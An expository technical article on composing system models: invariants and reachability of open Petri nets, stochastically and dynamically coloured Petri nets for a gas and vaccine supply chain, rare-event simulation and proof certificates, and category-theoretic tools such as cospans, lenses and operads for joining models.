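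In practice, this means finding the invariants of each part and matching their weights at the shared places, sometimes after rescaling the invariants. Suppose one net models unpacking boxes of 20 vials, so 20 × boxes + vials stays constant, and another models drawing 10 doses from each vial, so 10 × vials + doses stays constant. The weight on vials is 1 in the first invariant and 10 in the second. Multiplying the first invariant by 10 makes the weights agree, so the joined net keeps 200 × boxes + 10 × vials + doses constant.

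An invariant that gives the shared places zero weight still holds after the net is joined to any other net at those places, so checking it doesn't require examining the other net. For example, if a clinic's net shares only its stock of vaccines, the total number of free and busy nurses stays constant whatever the clinic is connected to.

The rule also applies to shared equipment. Two customers each have a net in which the same tanker is either idle or serving that customer. Joining the nets at "idle" gives the invariant idle + serving first + serving second = 1, so the tanker can't serve both at once and one customer has to wait for the other. The invariant doesn't limit how long the wait lasts, so it doesn't rule out the first customer's tank running dry.

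Some pairs of nets have no nonzero invariants that match. Suppose a clinic forwards each order to a regional office, which splits it into two orders and sends both back. An invariant of the clinic's net must give an order the same weight at the clinic as at the regional office. An invariant of the regional office's net must give an order there twice the weight of one at the clinic. Only zero weights satisfy both conditions. The number of orders is bounded in each net alone, but it can double on every round trip once the nets are joined.

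The word "restriction" needs a small qualification. *Additive Invariants of Open Petri Nets* (2023) points out that joining can merge two places in the same part. Each then takes the weight of the merged place. If a modeller connected boxes and vials to the same place by mistake, the two would need equal weights, and the invariant 20 × boxes + vials would be lost.

### Why reachability doesn't combine as neatly

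*Open Petri Nets* (Baez and Master, 2018) defines this kind of joining precisely. An open Petri net is a Petri net with a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and a function from each set to the net's places. These functions mark where tokens can enter or leave. To join one net's outputs to another's inputs, we put the nets side by side and merge two places whenever the same interface point maps to both. *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) uses a version without separate inputs and outputs, and builds the epidemic net by joining an infection net and a recovery net at *I*.

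The reachability relation of an open net pairs each marking of the inputs with every marking of the outputs that the net can turn it into, with no tokens left elsewhere. Baez and Master show that combining the relations of two nets can give the wrong relation for the joined net, so we can't always discard the inside of each net and keep only this summary.

The example has four transitions, which we can read as steps in a delivery. A haulier drives boxes from the factory to the depot entrance, and from the depot exit to the clinic door. The health service moves boxes from the depot entrance to the depot exit, and from the clinic door to the clinic refrigerator. The haulier's net and the health service's net share the depot entrance, the depot exit and the clinic door.

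On its own, the haulier's net can take a box from the factory only as far as the depot entrance, and the health service's net can get a box into the refrigerator only if it starts at the clinic door. To compose the two relations, we look for a marking of the shared places where the haulier can finish and the health service can start. The only such marking has no boxes, so according to the composed relation no box from the factory reaches the refrigerator. In the joined net, a box gets there in four steps, with three handovers between the two organisations. The composed relation misses this route because it allows only one handover.

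In general, if Reach(*P*) is the reachability relation of *P*, Baez and Master prove that

Reach(*Q*) ∘ Reach(*P*) ⊆ Reach(*P* joined to *Q*)

Every route in the composed relation is possible in the joined net, but the composed relation may miss some routes that the joined net allows. Category theorists call a translation "lax" when it guarantees only a one-way comparison like this. If the composed relation always equaled the joined net's relation, we could join the nets first or work out their relations first and get the same result.

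For safety, the inclusion points the wrong way. If the box contained a contaminated batch, the composed relation would wrongly imply that it could never reach the clinic. Composing relations can show that a bad state is reachable, but it can't show that one isn't. (If two nets run side by side without sharing any places, there is no such problem, and their relations combine exactly.)

Baez and Master conjecture that the two sides are equal for "one-way" nets, in which no transition puts tokens into an input place or takes them from an output place. The conjecture needs an extra condition, but it is true if each interface point marks its own place in both nets. The first net never needs tokens from the second, so we can move all of the first net's firings to the start of any sequence. After those firings, every token is in a shared place, and the second net can start.

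But Baez and Master also let several interface points mark the same place, and then equality can fail. Suppose three interface points match *p*₁ with *q*₁, *p*₁ with *q*₂, and *p*₂ with *q*₂. Joining merges all four places into one, so a transition that takes tokens from *q*₁ can use a token that the first net put in *p*₂. The composed relation omits this because no single interface point links *p*₂ to *q*₁.

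Even the corrected version wouldn't help much with a supply chain, because trucks come back.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

The reachability relation does not combine exactly when nets are joined, because it keeps only the start and end of each process. Baez and Master also assign each net a category of all its processes, and these categories do combine exactly. But they contain every internal step, so they are no simpler than the nets.

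*Compositional model checking of concurrent systems, with Petri nets* (Sobociński, 2016) uses "nets with boundaries", which join at transitions rather than at places. If a transition moves a token from *A* to *B*, we can cut it in half, leaving *A* in one part and *B* in the other. Each part becomes a machine whose states are its markings and whose steps are labelled with the boundary ports they use. When the parts are joined, a step that uses a shared port can happen only if the other part makes a matching step at the same time. Turning the nets into machines and then joining them gives the same result as joining the nets first.

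In the delivery example, the haulier's machine would include the sequence "hand over at the entrance, collect at the exit, hand over at the clinic door". The health service's machine has a matching sequence, so the route to the refrigerator is no longer missing.

When a net is cut through its transitions, invariants of the parts still add up to an invariant of the whole, but the whole can have others that don't come from the parts. For example, if the cut goes through a transition that moves a token from *A* to *B*, then *A* + *B* stays constant in the whole, but neither part keeps its own count constant.

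A program can also simplify the machines before joining them. Steps that use no boundary port can't be observed from outside a part, so the program can replace the part with a smaller machine that allows the same sequences of exchanges. *Reachability via Compositionality in Petri nets* (Sobociński and Stephens, 2013) introduced a way to check reachability part by part, for nets with at most one token in each place. The tool Penrose automates this method.

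Sobociński's example is a binary counter with a separate net for each bit. Getting from all zeros to all ones takes 2ⁿ − 1 firings for *n* bits, or over a million for 20 bits. Penrose adds one bit at a time and simplifies after each step. After the first join, the simplified machine is the same as before, so adding more bits never makes it larger and the work grows only in proportion to *n*. A counter is an unusually favorable case because its parts are identical and each exchanges very little with its neighbors. Sobociński reports that Penrose also beat other tools on several standard benchmarks, but a person has to decide where to divide the net.

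ARIA has funded two projects that take these ideas in other directions, and lists both as active. Amar Hadzihasanovic and Diana Kessler at Tallinn University of Technology are working on multimodal Petri nets, whose places and transitions change when the system switches mode. A clinic that loses mains power, for example, might gain a generator to refuel and lose the option of accepting new stock. An ordinary net would need to contain the transitions for both modes from the start, with extra places to switch them on and off.

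Alex Kavvos at the University of Bristol leads the other project, "Event Structures as World Models". An event structure lists events and records which depend on others, which exclude each other and which can happen independently. If a depot has one truck, sending it north and sending it south exclude each other, its arrival depends on its departure, and a refrigerator repair at a clinic can happen at any time. "Unfolding" a Petri net turns it into an event structure with a separate event for every firing, so the truck's second trip is a different event from its first.

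Unfolding is straightforward when no place ever holds more than one token. But with two identical trucks at the depot, the event structure has two possible first departures, while the net has only one. *Universal Properties of Petri Net Unfoldings* (Lechenne and Paquet, 2026) studies two ways to handle this mismatch: recording that the two departures are interchangeable, or giving every token its own identity so that the net also distinguishes which truck left.

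## How can one net combine discrete events, continuous change and chance?

A stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net (SDCPN) is a Petri net whose tokens carry numbers. The numbers can change continuously and randomly while a token stays in a place, and transitions can fire at random times or when a number reaches a limit. A single net could therefore represent a vaccine truck's departure, the slow warming of its cargo and the chance that its engine fails. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs in the early 2000s at the Netherlands' National Aerospace Laboratory to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, and ARIA's programme is now building on them.

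### Events that race each other

HASH, which develops modelling software for ARIA's programme, built up the gas delivery model one feature at a time in a post on Ink & Switch's site, starting with random delays. Each enabled transition has a rate λ, which means that it fires within a short time d*t* with probability λ d*t*. Its average delay is 1/λ, so a higher rate means a shorter wait. (The post calls λ an average delay at one point, but it is a rate.)

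Suppose the first customer's tank is half full and a tanker is on its way. The customer draws units of nitrogen at a rate of 0.80 per hour, units boil off at 0.16 per hour, and the tanker arrives at a rate of 1/6 per hour. The probability that none of these events has happened after *t* hours is

e^(−0.80*t*) × e^(−0.16*t*) × e^(−*t*/6) = e^(−1.127*t*)

The total rate is 1.127 events per hour, so the next event comes after about 53 minutes on average. Each kind of event comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. That gives 0.80/1.127 ≈ 0.71 for a customer draw, 0.14 for boil-off and 0.15 for the tanker.

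We can now calculate the risk that the tank runs dry while waiting for the shared tanker, where 16 units of gas last about 17 hours but a delivery can take 19. If the tanker is free and leaves at once, the tank runs dry only if 16 units are lost before the tanker arrives. The next event is a lost unit (a draw or boil-off) with probability 0.96/1.127 ≈ 0.852, and this must happen 16 times in a row, so the risk is 0.852¹⁶, or about 8%. If the tanker is still driving to the other customer, a similar calculation over all three legs of its trip gives a risk of 51%.

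Most of the 8% comes from the unrealistic assumption that delays are exponential, which means a six-hour journey sometimes takes a few minutes and sometimes a day. If the journey always took six hours, the risk would be about 1 in 3,000.

Changing only the distribution would cause a different problem, because the simulator redraws all the delays after every event. Redrawing is harmless for exponential delays, since the chance of arriving in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the tanker has been driving. With most other distributions, a new draw would return the tanker to the start of its journey even if it had almost arrived, so the model has to store how far the tanker has got.

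### Tokens with data

Petri net researchers call the data on a token its colour. The next version of the gas model has three customers, one of whom needs oxygen, and three tankers, two for nitrogen and one for oxygen. Each tanker's token records its gas. A guard, a condition on the data, blocks a dispatch if the tanker's gas doesn't match the order, so an oxygen order may wait while a nitrogen tanker stands idle. According to HASH, switching one tanker from nitrogen to oxygen can eliminate the oxygen shortages without enlarging the fleet.

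While a token stays in a place, its data can also follow a differential equation, d*x* = *f*(*x*) d*t*. This solves the problem with journey times. When a tanker leaves, the model draws a journey time in hours from a lognormal distribution, which makes very short trips unlikely but allows long delays, and stores it on the token. The number falls by one every hour, and the tanker arrives when the number reaches zero.

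A single token now represents each tank and carries its level and pressure. Pressure builds faster in a fuller tank because the gas has less room. When the pressure reaches 8 units, a relief valve opens and 0.4 units of liquid escape as gas. Keeping a tank fuller therefore wastes more gas, though it makes shortages less likely.

A firing rate can depend on the data too. In a second model, which describes a fleet of eight trucks, each truck's most worn component sets its breakdown rate, so replacing the brakes doesn't lower the rate when the engine is the most worn component.

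The last feature is noise:

d*x* = *f*(*x*) d*t* + σ(*x*) d*B*

Here *B* is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement, and σ sets its strength. If σ is constant, the noise alone has a standard deviation of σ√*t* after *t* hours. If the gas level fell by 0.96 an hour on average with σ = 0.5, the last 16 units would run out in about 17 hours, give or take two. But noise on the gas level would sometimes raise it without a delivery, so it makes more sense to add noise to something that can move both ways, such as demand or the weather. The truck model adds it to road conditions.

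### The twelve parts

Everdij and Blom (2010), in *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata, Stochastic Differential Equations and Petri Nets*, define a stochastically and dynamically coloured Petri net (SDCPN) as having twelve parts. Their example is an aircraft whose engine and navigation system fail and recover at random. When either is broken, the aircraft's motion follows a different equation.

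| Part | What it specifies | Aircraft example |
|---|---|---|
| 𝒫 | Places | Seven: normal flight, abnormal flight, landed, and working or broken for each system |
| 𝒯 | Transitions, which fire at a boundary, after a random delay or immediately | Two for landing, four for failures and repairs, three for changes of flight mode |
| 𝒜 | Arcs, which consume a token, require one without consuming it, or require an empty place | A broken engine changes the flight mode and stays broken |
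| 𝒩 | Which place and transition each arc connects | The lines in the diagram |
| 𝒮 | The types of data | Six numbers, or none |
| 𝒞 | The type of data in each place | Position and velocity for the aircraft, none for the two systems |
| ℐ | Probabilities for the starting tokens and data | One aircraft in normal flight, both systems working |
| 𝒱 | How data change on average | The equations of flight |
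| 𝒲 | The strength of the noise | Wind |
| 𝒢 | The boundaries at which guarded transitions fire | Touchdown |
| 𝒟 | The rates of random delays | Constant failure and repair rates |
| ℱ | Probabilities for the tokens and data that a firing produces | Position and velocity carry over unchanged |

Unlike the oxygen check, a guard in this definition makes its transition fire when the data hit the boundary of a given set. A modeller can imitate a yes-or-no condition with a random delay whose rate drops to zero when the condition fails.

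The landing guard in the example contains a mistake. According to the text, the aircraft has landed when its height and vertical speed are both zero. But the boundary of the set in the definition also includes states where only one is zero, so an aircraft that levels off at cruising height counts as landed. Someone who knows aircraft could find this error because the guard is a single line of the model.

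Five extra rules settle ties between transitions that could fire at the same instant. For example, immediate transitions go first, and if two firings exclude each other, the model picks one at random with equal probability.

An ordinary Petri net leaves the order of events open, but the rules of an SDCPN give every choice a probability. This is a drawback when modelling the human decisions in a vaccine chain. If a modeller assumes that a district officer overrides the schedule 5% of the time, every result depends on that guess.

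The definition also makes continuous exchange between tokens awkward, because a token's equation can use only that token's own data. For example, a box of vaccines warms at a rate that depends on the truck's temperature, so the box and the truck can't be separate tokens during the journey. The modeller has to put both temperatures on one token, then split it when the driver unloads the box. Port-Hamiltonian systems handle this kind of exchange directly, through their ports.

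### The same process in another form

Control theorists often describe such systems as general stochastic hybrid systems. These have a list of modes, each with its own differential equation and noise. The system jumps to a new state, often in another mode, at a random time or when it hits a boundary. Everdij and Blom proved in 2006 that SDCPNs and these hybrid systems can represent each other. The two versions are probabilistically equivalent, so an event such as a collision within an hour has the same probability in both.

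To convert a net, we list every arrangement of tokens that it can reach, except those that an immediate transition ends. Each remaining arrangement becomes a mode, and the data on all the tokens become one vector. The aircraft net gives eight modes, since the two systems can be in four combinations and the aircraft is either flying or landed.

Modelling ten such aircraft takes ten copies of the net, with 70 places in all. The equivalent hybrid system has 8¹⁰ modes, which is over a billion, so it helps to write the model as a net and use the hybrid system for the theory. Everdij and Blom build the aircraft net by connecting separate small nets for the aircraft, engine and navigation system.

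Everdij and Blom state the conditions for the equivalence in a longer chapter from 2010. A net converts to a hybrid system if no immediate transition can fire at the start and the number of tokens stays finite. The theorem wouldn't apply, for example, if unfilled orders could accumulate without limit. To convert to a net, a hybrid system must have finitely many modes, and each differential equation must uniquely determine the probabilities of its solutions.

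The conversion lets us apply known theorems about hybrid systems, including one that gives the strong Markov property. A process is Markov if its future depends only on its present state, not on how it got there. Under the strong version, this is still true when the "present" is a random moment, such as the first time the tank falls to 4 units. A simulator can then save the state at that moment and restart from it any number of times. The saved state has to be complete. If it includes the tank's level but not the tanker's remaining journey time, the restarted runs will have the wrong probabilities.

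That theorem has its own technical conditions, including that the expected number of jumps in any finite time must be finite. The relief valve meets this condition because it releases a fixed amount of gas each time it opens, so the pressure needs time to build up again. If each opening released half as much as the last, the valve could open infinitely many times in an hour.

The rates of change must also be bounded. Strictly, this excludes even the cold box, because *k*(*E* − *T*) is unbounded if *T* can be any number. A modeller can either restrict the range of *T* or use hybrid stochastic differential equations, a third equivalent form from the same chapter that allows rates to grow in proportion to the state.

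### Why exhaustive checks stop working

If an ordinary net can reach only finitely many markings, a program can list them all and look for a bad one. Once a token carries a real number that changes continuously, the net has infinitely many states, so the program can't list them all. HASH acknowledged that exhaustive checks no longer apply directly, and called formal guarantees for models with continuous state and random dynamics an open research problem.

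Some simple proofs about ordinary Petri nets also apply to an SDCPN. If we remove the data, the times and the arcs that require an empty place, and give each possible output its own transition, we get an ordinary Petri net that allows every order of events the SDCPN allows. So if the tanker is always in exactly one place in the ordinary net, the same is true in the SDCPN. But when the gas level is a number on a token, counting tokens can't show whether the tank is empty.

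People mostly use simulation instead. The Monte Carlo method runs the model many times and counts the failures, so 100 failures in 10,000 runs give an estimated failure probability of 1%. This works badly for rare events. If the true probability is one in a billion, it takes a billion runs on average to see one failure, and about 100 billion to estimate the probability to within roughly 10%. If a million runs produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about three in a million.

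### Simulating one-in-a-billion events

Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often than they really happen, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a tanker breaks down on one trip in 1,000. We could simulate breakdowns on half the trips, then count each failure that follows a breakdown as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure and each failure without one as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 failures. The weighted average is still correct, and far more runs include a breakdown.

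In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024), Zaker, Blom and colleagues point out that it can be hard to decide which events to make more common and by how much. The correction factors also become less reliable as the number of random variables grows.

They use an interacting particle system, which leaves the model's probabilities alone and divides the path to failure into stages. For a gas tank, the stages could be falling to 12 units, then 8, then 4, then zero. Many simulated runs, called particles, start together. The program discards the ones that don't reach the next stage in time, and copies the others until the original number is restored. The probability of failure is the product

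γ = γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γₘ

where γₖ is the chance of reaching stage *k* from the stage before. Nine stages with a chance of 1 in 10 each give one in a billion, and with 1,000 particles this takes only 9,000 partial runs. The strong Markov property justifies restarting from the copies, because each particle reaches a stage at its own random time.

Zaker and colleagues tested the method on two self-driving cars that move into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One car can notice the other and turn back. The stages are six nested ellipses around each car, and a collision means the innermost ellipses touch. With a small awareness zone, the method gave a collision probability of about 1.9 in 10,000, close to plain Monte Carlo's 1.8 in 10,000. With a zone about 10% larger, the method gave about 5 in 10 million, while plain Monte Carlo gave zero.

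The result is still an estimate and can be badly wrong. If no particle reaches the next stage, the method also returns zero. The choice of stages matters too. If the worst shortages begin with a rare failure at the gas plant while the tanks are still full, stages based on tank level may discard the few runs in which the plant fails.

### An estimate is not a proof

A simulation estimate of a failure probability and a proved bound on it rest on different kinds of evidence. Simulation might give a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 4%, but about one in twenty such intervals misses the true value. A proof that the probability is at most 5% holds for the model regardless of the results of any set of runs.

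The difference matters more when a program searches for a good policy by simulation. Suppose 1,000 dispatch policies each fail 0.5% of the time, and the program tries each one in 1,000 runs. Each policy has a 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of never failing in its runs, so about seven will show no failures. Testing the chosen policy on new runs would correct this, as long as the program doesn't use those runs to choose again.

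Proofs about random continuous systems exist, so the open problem is mainly to extend them to larger and more general systems. *ProbReach* (2014) introduces a tool that computes an interval guaranteed to contain the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and users can make the interval as narrow as they like. *A New Framework for Bounding Reachability Probabilities of Continuous-time Stochastic Systems* (2023) gives upper and lower bounds on such probabilities without sampling.

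Xia and Cosner (2026), in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, cover noisy systems that jump when they hit a boundary. Their certificate is a function *V* of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 20 in every unsafe state. Between jumps, *V* falls on average at a fixed minimum rate, and at a jump it doesn't rise on average. The chance that *V* ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push its average above 1. The steady fall also means the system can't wander forever without reaching either its target or an unsafe state, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 95%.

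One example is a hopping robot that has to get rid of excess energy. A search program found a candidate for *V* by testing the conditions on a grid of points, and a second program divided the states into boxes and checked each box as a whole. The second program rejected the first candidate because *V* must be at least 10 in every unsafe state, and it fell short by 0.005 between grid points. After a correction, the check passed, which proved that the robot succeeds with probability at least 90%. In 6,000 simulated runs the robot succeeded 99.97% of the time, so the 90% bound is much weaker than the simulated rate, but it is proven.

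These methods are some way from covering a whole SDCPN, which has jumps both at boundaries and at random times. Xia and Cosner treat the boundary jumps, and earlier certificates treated the random ones. Zaker and colleagues describe a way to turn random jumps into boundary jumps by adding a hidden clock that starts at a random value and runs down to zero at the jump rate. But Xia and Cosner's theorem requires the state after every jump to be at least a minimum distance from the boundary, or to be moving away from it at a minimum speed or faster. The hidden clock can start arbitrarily close to zero and always runs towards it, so the theorem doesn't cover random jumps converted this way.

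Their examples also have only two to four numbers in the state, while the truck model has at least 152, from eight trucks with 19 fields each.

The methods developed specifically for SDCPNs still rely on sampling. In the Manifund funding page *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, Jade Master of Coherence Research reports an initial way to check SDCPNs using Monte Carlo optimisation. Master's team plans to develop a logic for stating safety requirements over time, and theorems about composition that would keep the number of states manageable. A general theory of joining these nets is also unfinished. Master and Moeller call their category theory of coloured Petri nets a first step towards one for SDCPNs, and they only conjecture that it extends to coloured nets with open boundaries.

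## How does category theory join models written in different formalisms?

None of the formalisms so far covers a whole vaccine chain well. Port-Hamiltonian systems leave out the dispatcher's decisions, and coloured Petri nets are awkward for modelling heat exchange. A national model would probably mix several formalisms, so its builders need rules for connecting models and for translating one kind into another. Category theory lets them state these rules precisely and prove them consistent.

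### Objects, maps and functors

A category consists of objects and maps between them. If a map *f* goes from *A* to *B* and a map *g* goes from *B* to *C*, their composite *g*∘*f* goes from *A* to *C*. Composition must be associative, so *h*∘(*g*∘*f*) = (*h*∘*g*)∘*f*, and each object must have an identity map that leaves any map composed with it unchanged.

Sets and functions form a category, but the maps in other categories don't have to be functions. In a category of open Petri nets, the objects are interfaces, and a net with inputs *M* and outputs *N* is a map from *M* to *N*. We compose two maps by joining the nets. Composition is associative, so when we join three nets in a row, it doesn't matter which pair we join first.

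A functor *F* translates one category into another. It sends objects to objects and maps to maps, and it preserves identities and composition:

*F*(*g*∘*f*) = *F*(*g*)∘*F*(*f*)

If the maps are models, this equation means that joining two models and then translating the result is the same as translating each model and then joining the translations. Without it, the answer to a safety question could depend on whether someone translated the clinic and truck models separately or together.

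### Gluing shared parts

In *Double Categories of Open Systems*, Baez (2025) distinguishes two ways to connect systems. The first identifies variables of one system with variables of the other, as when two Petri nets share a place. The second feeds the outputs of one system into the inputs of the other.

The usual tool for gluing is a cospan, a pair of functions pointing at the same set:

*M* → *S* ← *N*

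For an open Petri net, *S* is the set of places, and the functions mark its inputs and outputs. Joining this net to *N* → *S*′ ← *K* merges places that the same point of *N* maps to, as before. Category theorists call the result a pushout.

A Petri net has transitions as well as a set of places. Brendan Fong's decorated cospans add this kind of extra information to a set as a decoration. Each set *S* has a set *F*(*S*) of possible decorations, such as all the systems of differential equations with variables in *S*, and a rule for combining the decorations of two parts.

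Researchers used this method for circuits, random processes and chemical reactions, but *Structured Versus Decorated Cospans* (Baez, Courser and Vasilakopoulou, 2021) reports that many of the applications were flawed. Joining three nets in different orders can give diagrams that differ only in the labels on their transitions. Because *F*(*S*) is only a set, these count as different decorations, and the laws that the method relies on fail. Baez and colleagues fix this by making *F*(*S*) a category, with maps between decorations that differ only in their labels.

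*Open Systems* (Courser, 2020) also presents a simpler alternative, structured cospans. A functor turns each interface into a trivial system. For example, it turns a set of points into a Petri net with those points as its places and no transitions. Gluing then joins whole nets, so their transitions are included automatically. Fiadeiro and Schmitt had discovered structured cospans in 2007. Without knowing this, Baez and Courser reinvented them around 2020 and gave them the same name.

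Gluing two models together does not specify which one affects the other. Baez considers this realistic for natural systems because in physics, if one system can affect another, the second can generally affect the first. For example, a hot truck warms a cold box, and the box also cools the truck a little.

### Feeding outputs into inputs

Sensors and software usually do have a direction. A thermometer's reading affects the dispatcher, but the dispatcher doesn't affect the thermometer. The simplest model of such a part is a Moore machine, which has a set *X* of states, a set *I* of inputs, a set *O* of outputs and two functions:

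*r*: *X* → *O* (the readout)

*u*: *X* × *I* → *X* (the update)

For example, a counter could record whether the number of boxes loaded onto a truck is even (0) or odd (1). Each minute its input is 1 if someone loads a box and 0 if not. An input of 1 flips the state, and the output is the state itself.

Wiring has almost the same form. Suppose the parts inside a larger machine have outputs *O* and inputs *I*, and the larger machine has outputs *O*′ and inputs *I*′. The wiring is a lens, which is also a pair of functions:

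*w*: *O* → *O*′

*w*♯: *O* × *I*′ → *I*

The function *w* determines what people outside can see. The function *w*♯ works out the parts' inputs from their own outputs and the outside input. A Moore machine is itself a lens in which the state plays the role of both *O* and *I* on the inside. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, credit this view of machines to David Spivak, Christina Vasilakopoulou and their collaborators. Because machines and wirings are both lenses, we can compose them, which gives a new machine:

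*r*′(*x*) = *w*(*r*(*x*))

*u*′(*x*, *i*′) = *u*(*x*, *w*♯(*r*(*x*), *i*′))

At each step we read the outputs, use the wiring to find the inputs, and update the states. The outputs depend only on the current state, so feedback loops in the wiring never make the calculation circular.

Libkind and Myers use this to build a counter modulo 4 from two of the even-odd counters. Let *p* be the state of the one that keeps the ones digit and *q* the state of the one that keeps the twos digit, so the tally is 2*q* + *p*. The outside input *i* goes to the ones counter, whose output goes to the twos counter:

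*w*♯((*p*, *q*), *i*) = (*i*, *p*)

If someone loads a box every minute, the tally correctly runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. But *q* flips whenever *p* is 1, even when nobody loads a box, so a minute's pause after one box changes the tally from 1 to 3. *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (Corfield, 2025), a set of slides by a researcher funded by ARIA, repeats the example with the same mistake.

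Capucci and Myers describe a cascade that also sends the outside input to the second machine, so that *w*♯((*p*, *q*), *i*) = (*i*, (*p*, *i*)). With this wiring, we can use a twos counter that flips only when both its inputs are 1.

| Minute | Box loaded? | Tally with the original wiring | Tally with the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 3 | 1 |
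| 3 | yes | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 3 |

Both versions are valid compositions of lenses. Only someone who knows that the machine should count boxes can tell which one is right.

The same pattern works for differential equations if *u* gives the rate of change instead of the next state. For the cold box, *r*(*T*) = *T* and *u*(*T*, *E*) = *k*(*E* − *T*), and a wire from the truck supplies *E*. This wire carries no heat back to the truck, so a modeller who wants to include that heat flow has to add a wire in the other direction and an input for it in the truck's equation.

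The update can also return a set of possible next states or a probability distribution over them. When Capucci and Myers put two random machines side by side, they treat the machines' random choices as independent. Suppose two clinics each have a refrigerator that fails on 1% of days. The combined model then predicts that both fail on 0.01% of days. But if a shared power line causes every failure, both actually fail on 1% of days. To capture this, the modeller has to include the power line as a third machine wired to both refrigerators.

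### A grammar for wiring

An operad is a collection of operations that each combine several inputs into one output, with a rule for plugging operations into each other. In an operad of wiring diagrams, a diagram *d* takes a list of interfaces *J*₁, …, *J*ₙ and produces an outer interface *K*. For example, we can plug a diagram of a clinic into one box of a diagram of a district.

The operad is only a grammar. It determines which diagrams make sense, but not what is in the boxes. An algebra for the operad supplies the meaning. It gives each interface *J* a set Sys(*J*) of systems with that interface, and each diagram a function that assembles them:

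Sys(*J*₁) × … × Sys(*J*ₙ) → Sys(*K*)

These functions must respect nesting, so assembling each clinic and then the district has to give the same system as assembling every refrigerator, door and nurse from one large diagram. A grammar can have several algebras, so the same diagram of boxes and arrows could connect Moore machines in one algebra and differential equations in another.

*Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026) recounts Fong and Spivak's observation that the categories used for gluing are equivalent to algebras over an operad of cospans.

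Libkind and Myers still prefer the operad version for practical reasons. If an open net is a map from a left interface to a right interface, its designer has to tailor the interface to the particular net it will connect to. For example, a place that will merge with two places in that net needs two labels. (Such double labels break Baez and Master's conjecture about one-way nets.) With an operad, the designer labels the place once and the wiring diagram merges the places. Reachability is no easier to work out, because the same places still merge, but an auditor can see in the diagram where they merge.

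### Maps between systems

Systems can be compared as well as wired together. A modeller may want to say that a simple refrigerator model is a coarser version of a detailed one, or that a sequence of temperatures is a possible history of a box. Libkind and Myers's double operadic theory of systems, published in 2025, handles both wiring and comparison. It uses double categories, which have two kinds of maps. Corfield explains that one kind describes composition and the other behaviour.

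| | Open Petri nets | Moore machines |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | a finite set of ports | a set of inputs and a set of outputs |
| System | a net with a place for each port | states, a readout and an update |
| Interaction | a diagram that merges ports | a lens |
| Map between systems | sends places to places, transitions to transitions and ports to ports | sends states to states and translates inputs and outputs |

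For Moore machines, a map from machine 1 to machine 2 consists of a function σ on states, a function *h* on outputs and a function *h*♯ that translates inputs, possibly using the current output. They must satisfy two equations:

*r*₂(σ(*x*)) = *h*(*r*₁(*x*))

*u*₂(σ(*x*), *h*♯(*r*₁(*x*), *i*)) = σ(*u*₁(*x*, *i*))

The outputs have to match, and translating a state before a step must give the same result as translating it afterwards. For example, dropping *q* gives a map from the corrected box counter to the even-odd counter. We can't drop *p* instead and pass *i* on unchanged, because tallies of 0 and 1 both have *q* = 0, but one more box changes *q* to 1 only if the tally was 1.

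A machine's history is also a map, from a clock to the machine. The clock has states 0, 1, 2 and so on, and adds one at every step. The map picks a state of the machine for each time, and by the second equation, each state follows from the one before.

Earlier frameworks couldn't express most of these maps because the maps change the interface. The clock outputs a time and takes no real input, whereas the box counter takes a 0 or a 1. An ordinary operad algebra assigns each interface a set of systems, with no maps between them. In 2017 Baez and others replaced the sets with categories, which allow maps, but only between systems with the same interface. Libkind and Myers find the same limitation in an approach that Katis, Sabadini and Walters introduced in the 1990s. Courser's double categories allow maps between systems with different interfaces, but Libkind and Myers object that these double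 categories obscure the wiring and assume that every interface divides neatly into inputs and outputs.

Combining the two directions lets maps of the parts give a map of the whole, provided they are compatible with the wiring. A modeller could then replace a detailed refrigerator model with a coarse one that reports whole degrees, and everything connected to it would still have a matching coarse version. This fails if an alarm goes off above 7.2°C, because the alarm must distinguish 7.1°C from 7.4°C, and both round to 7°C.

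The equations are also strict. Suppose we want a coarse model of the cold box that rounds its temperature to the nearest degree every hour. At an outside temperature of 40°C, a box at 4.1°C warms to 4.46°C in an hour and a box at 4.4°C warms to 4.75°C. Both start at 4 in the coarse model, but one stays at 4 and the other moves to 5, so no deterministic coarse machine satisfies the equations. We could let the coarse box move to either 4 or 5, an over-approximation that is safe to use in proofs. But the maps of such machines in *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) require the sets of next states to be equal, and {4} isn't equal to {4, 5}. This case would need a looser kind of map that only requires one set to contain the other.

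### From a reaction network to its equations

A functor between modelling languages translates every model in one language into the other and preserves how models are joined. In *A Compositional Framework for Reaction Networks*, Baez and Pollard (2017) construct a functor that turns chemical reaction networks, which are equivalent to Petri nets, into differential equations.

The translation uses the law of mass action, under which a reaction's rate is a constant times the product of the amounts of its inputs. An example is an epidemic in which recovered people slowly lose their resistance, with rate constants β for infection, ρ for recovery and λ for loss of resistance.

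Baez and Pollard split the network in two. One part contains only infection:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI* − *f*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − *g*

The other part contains recovery and loss of resistance:

d*S*/d*t* = λ*R* + *f*

d*I*/d*t* = −ρ*I* + *g*

d*R*/d*t* = ρ*I* − λ*R*

The unknown functions *f* and *g* are flows of people from the infection part to the recovery part. To join the parts, we add the right-hand sides of their equations for each variable they share. The flows cancel, which leaves d*S*/d*t* = λ*R* − β*SI* and d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − ρ*I*, with the equation for *R* unchanged. We would get the same equations by joining the networks first. With 97 people susceptible, 3 infected, β = 0.002 and ρ = 0.1 per day, the infection part adds 0.582 cases a day and the recovery part removes 0.3, so the number of infected people grows by 0.282 a day.

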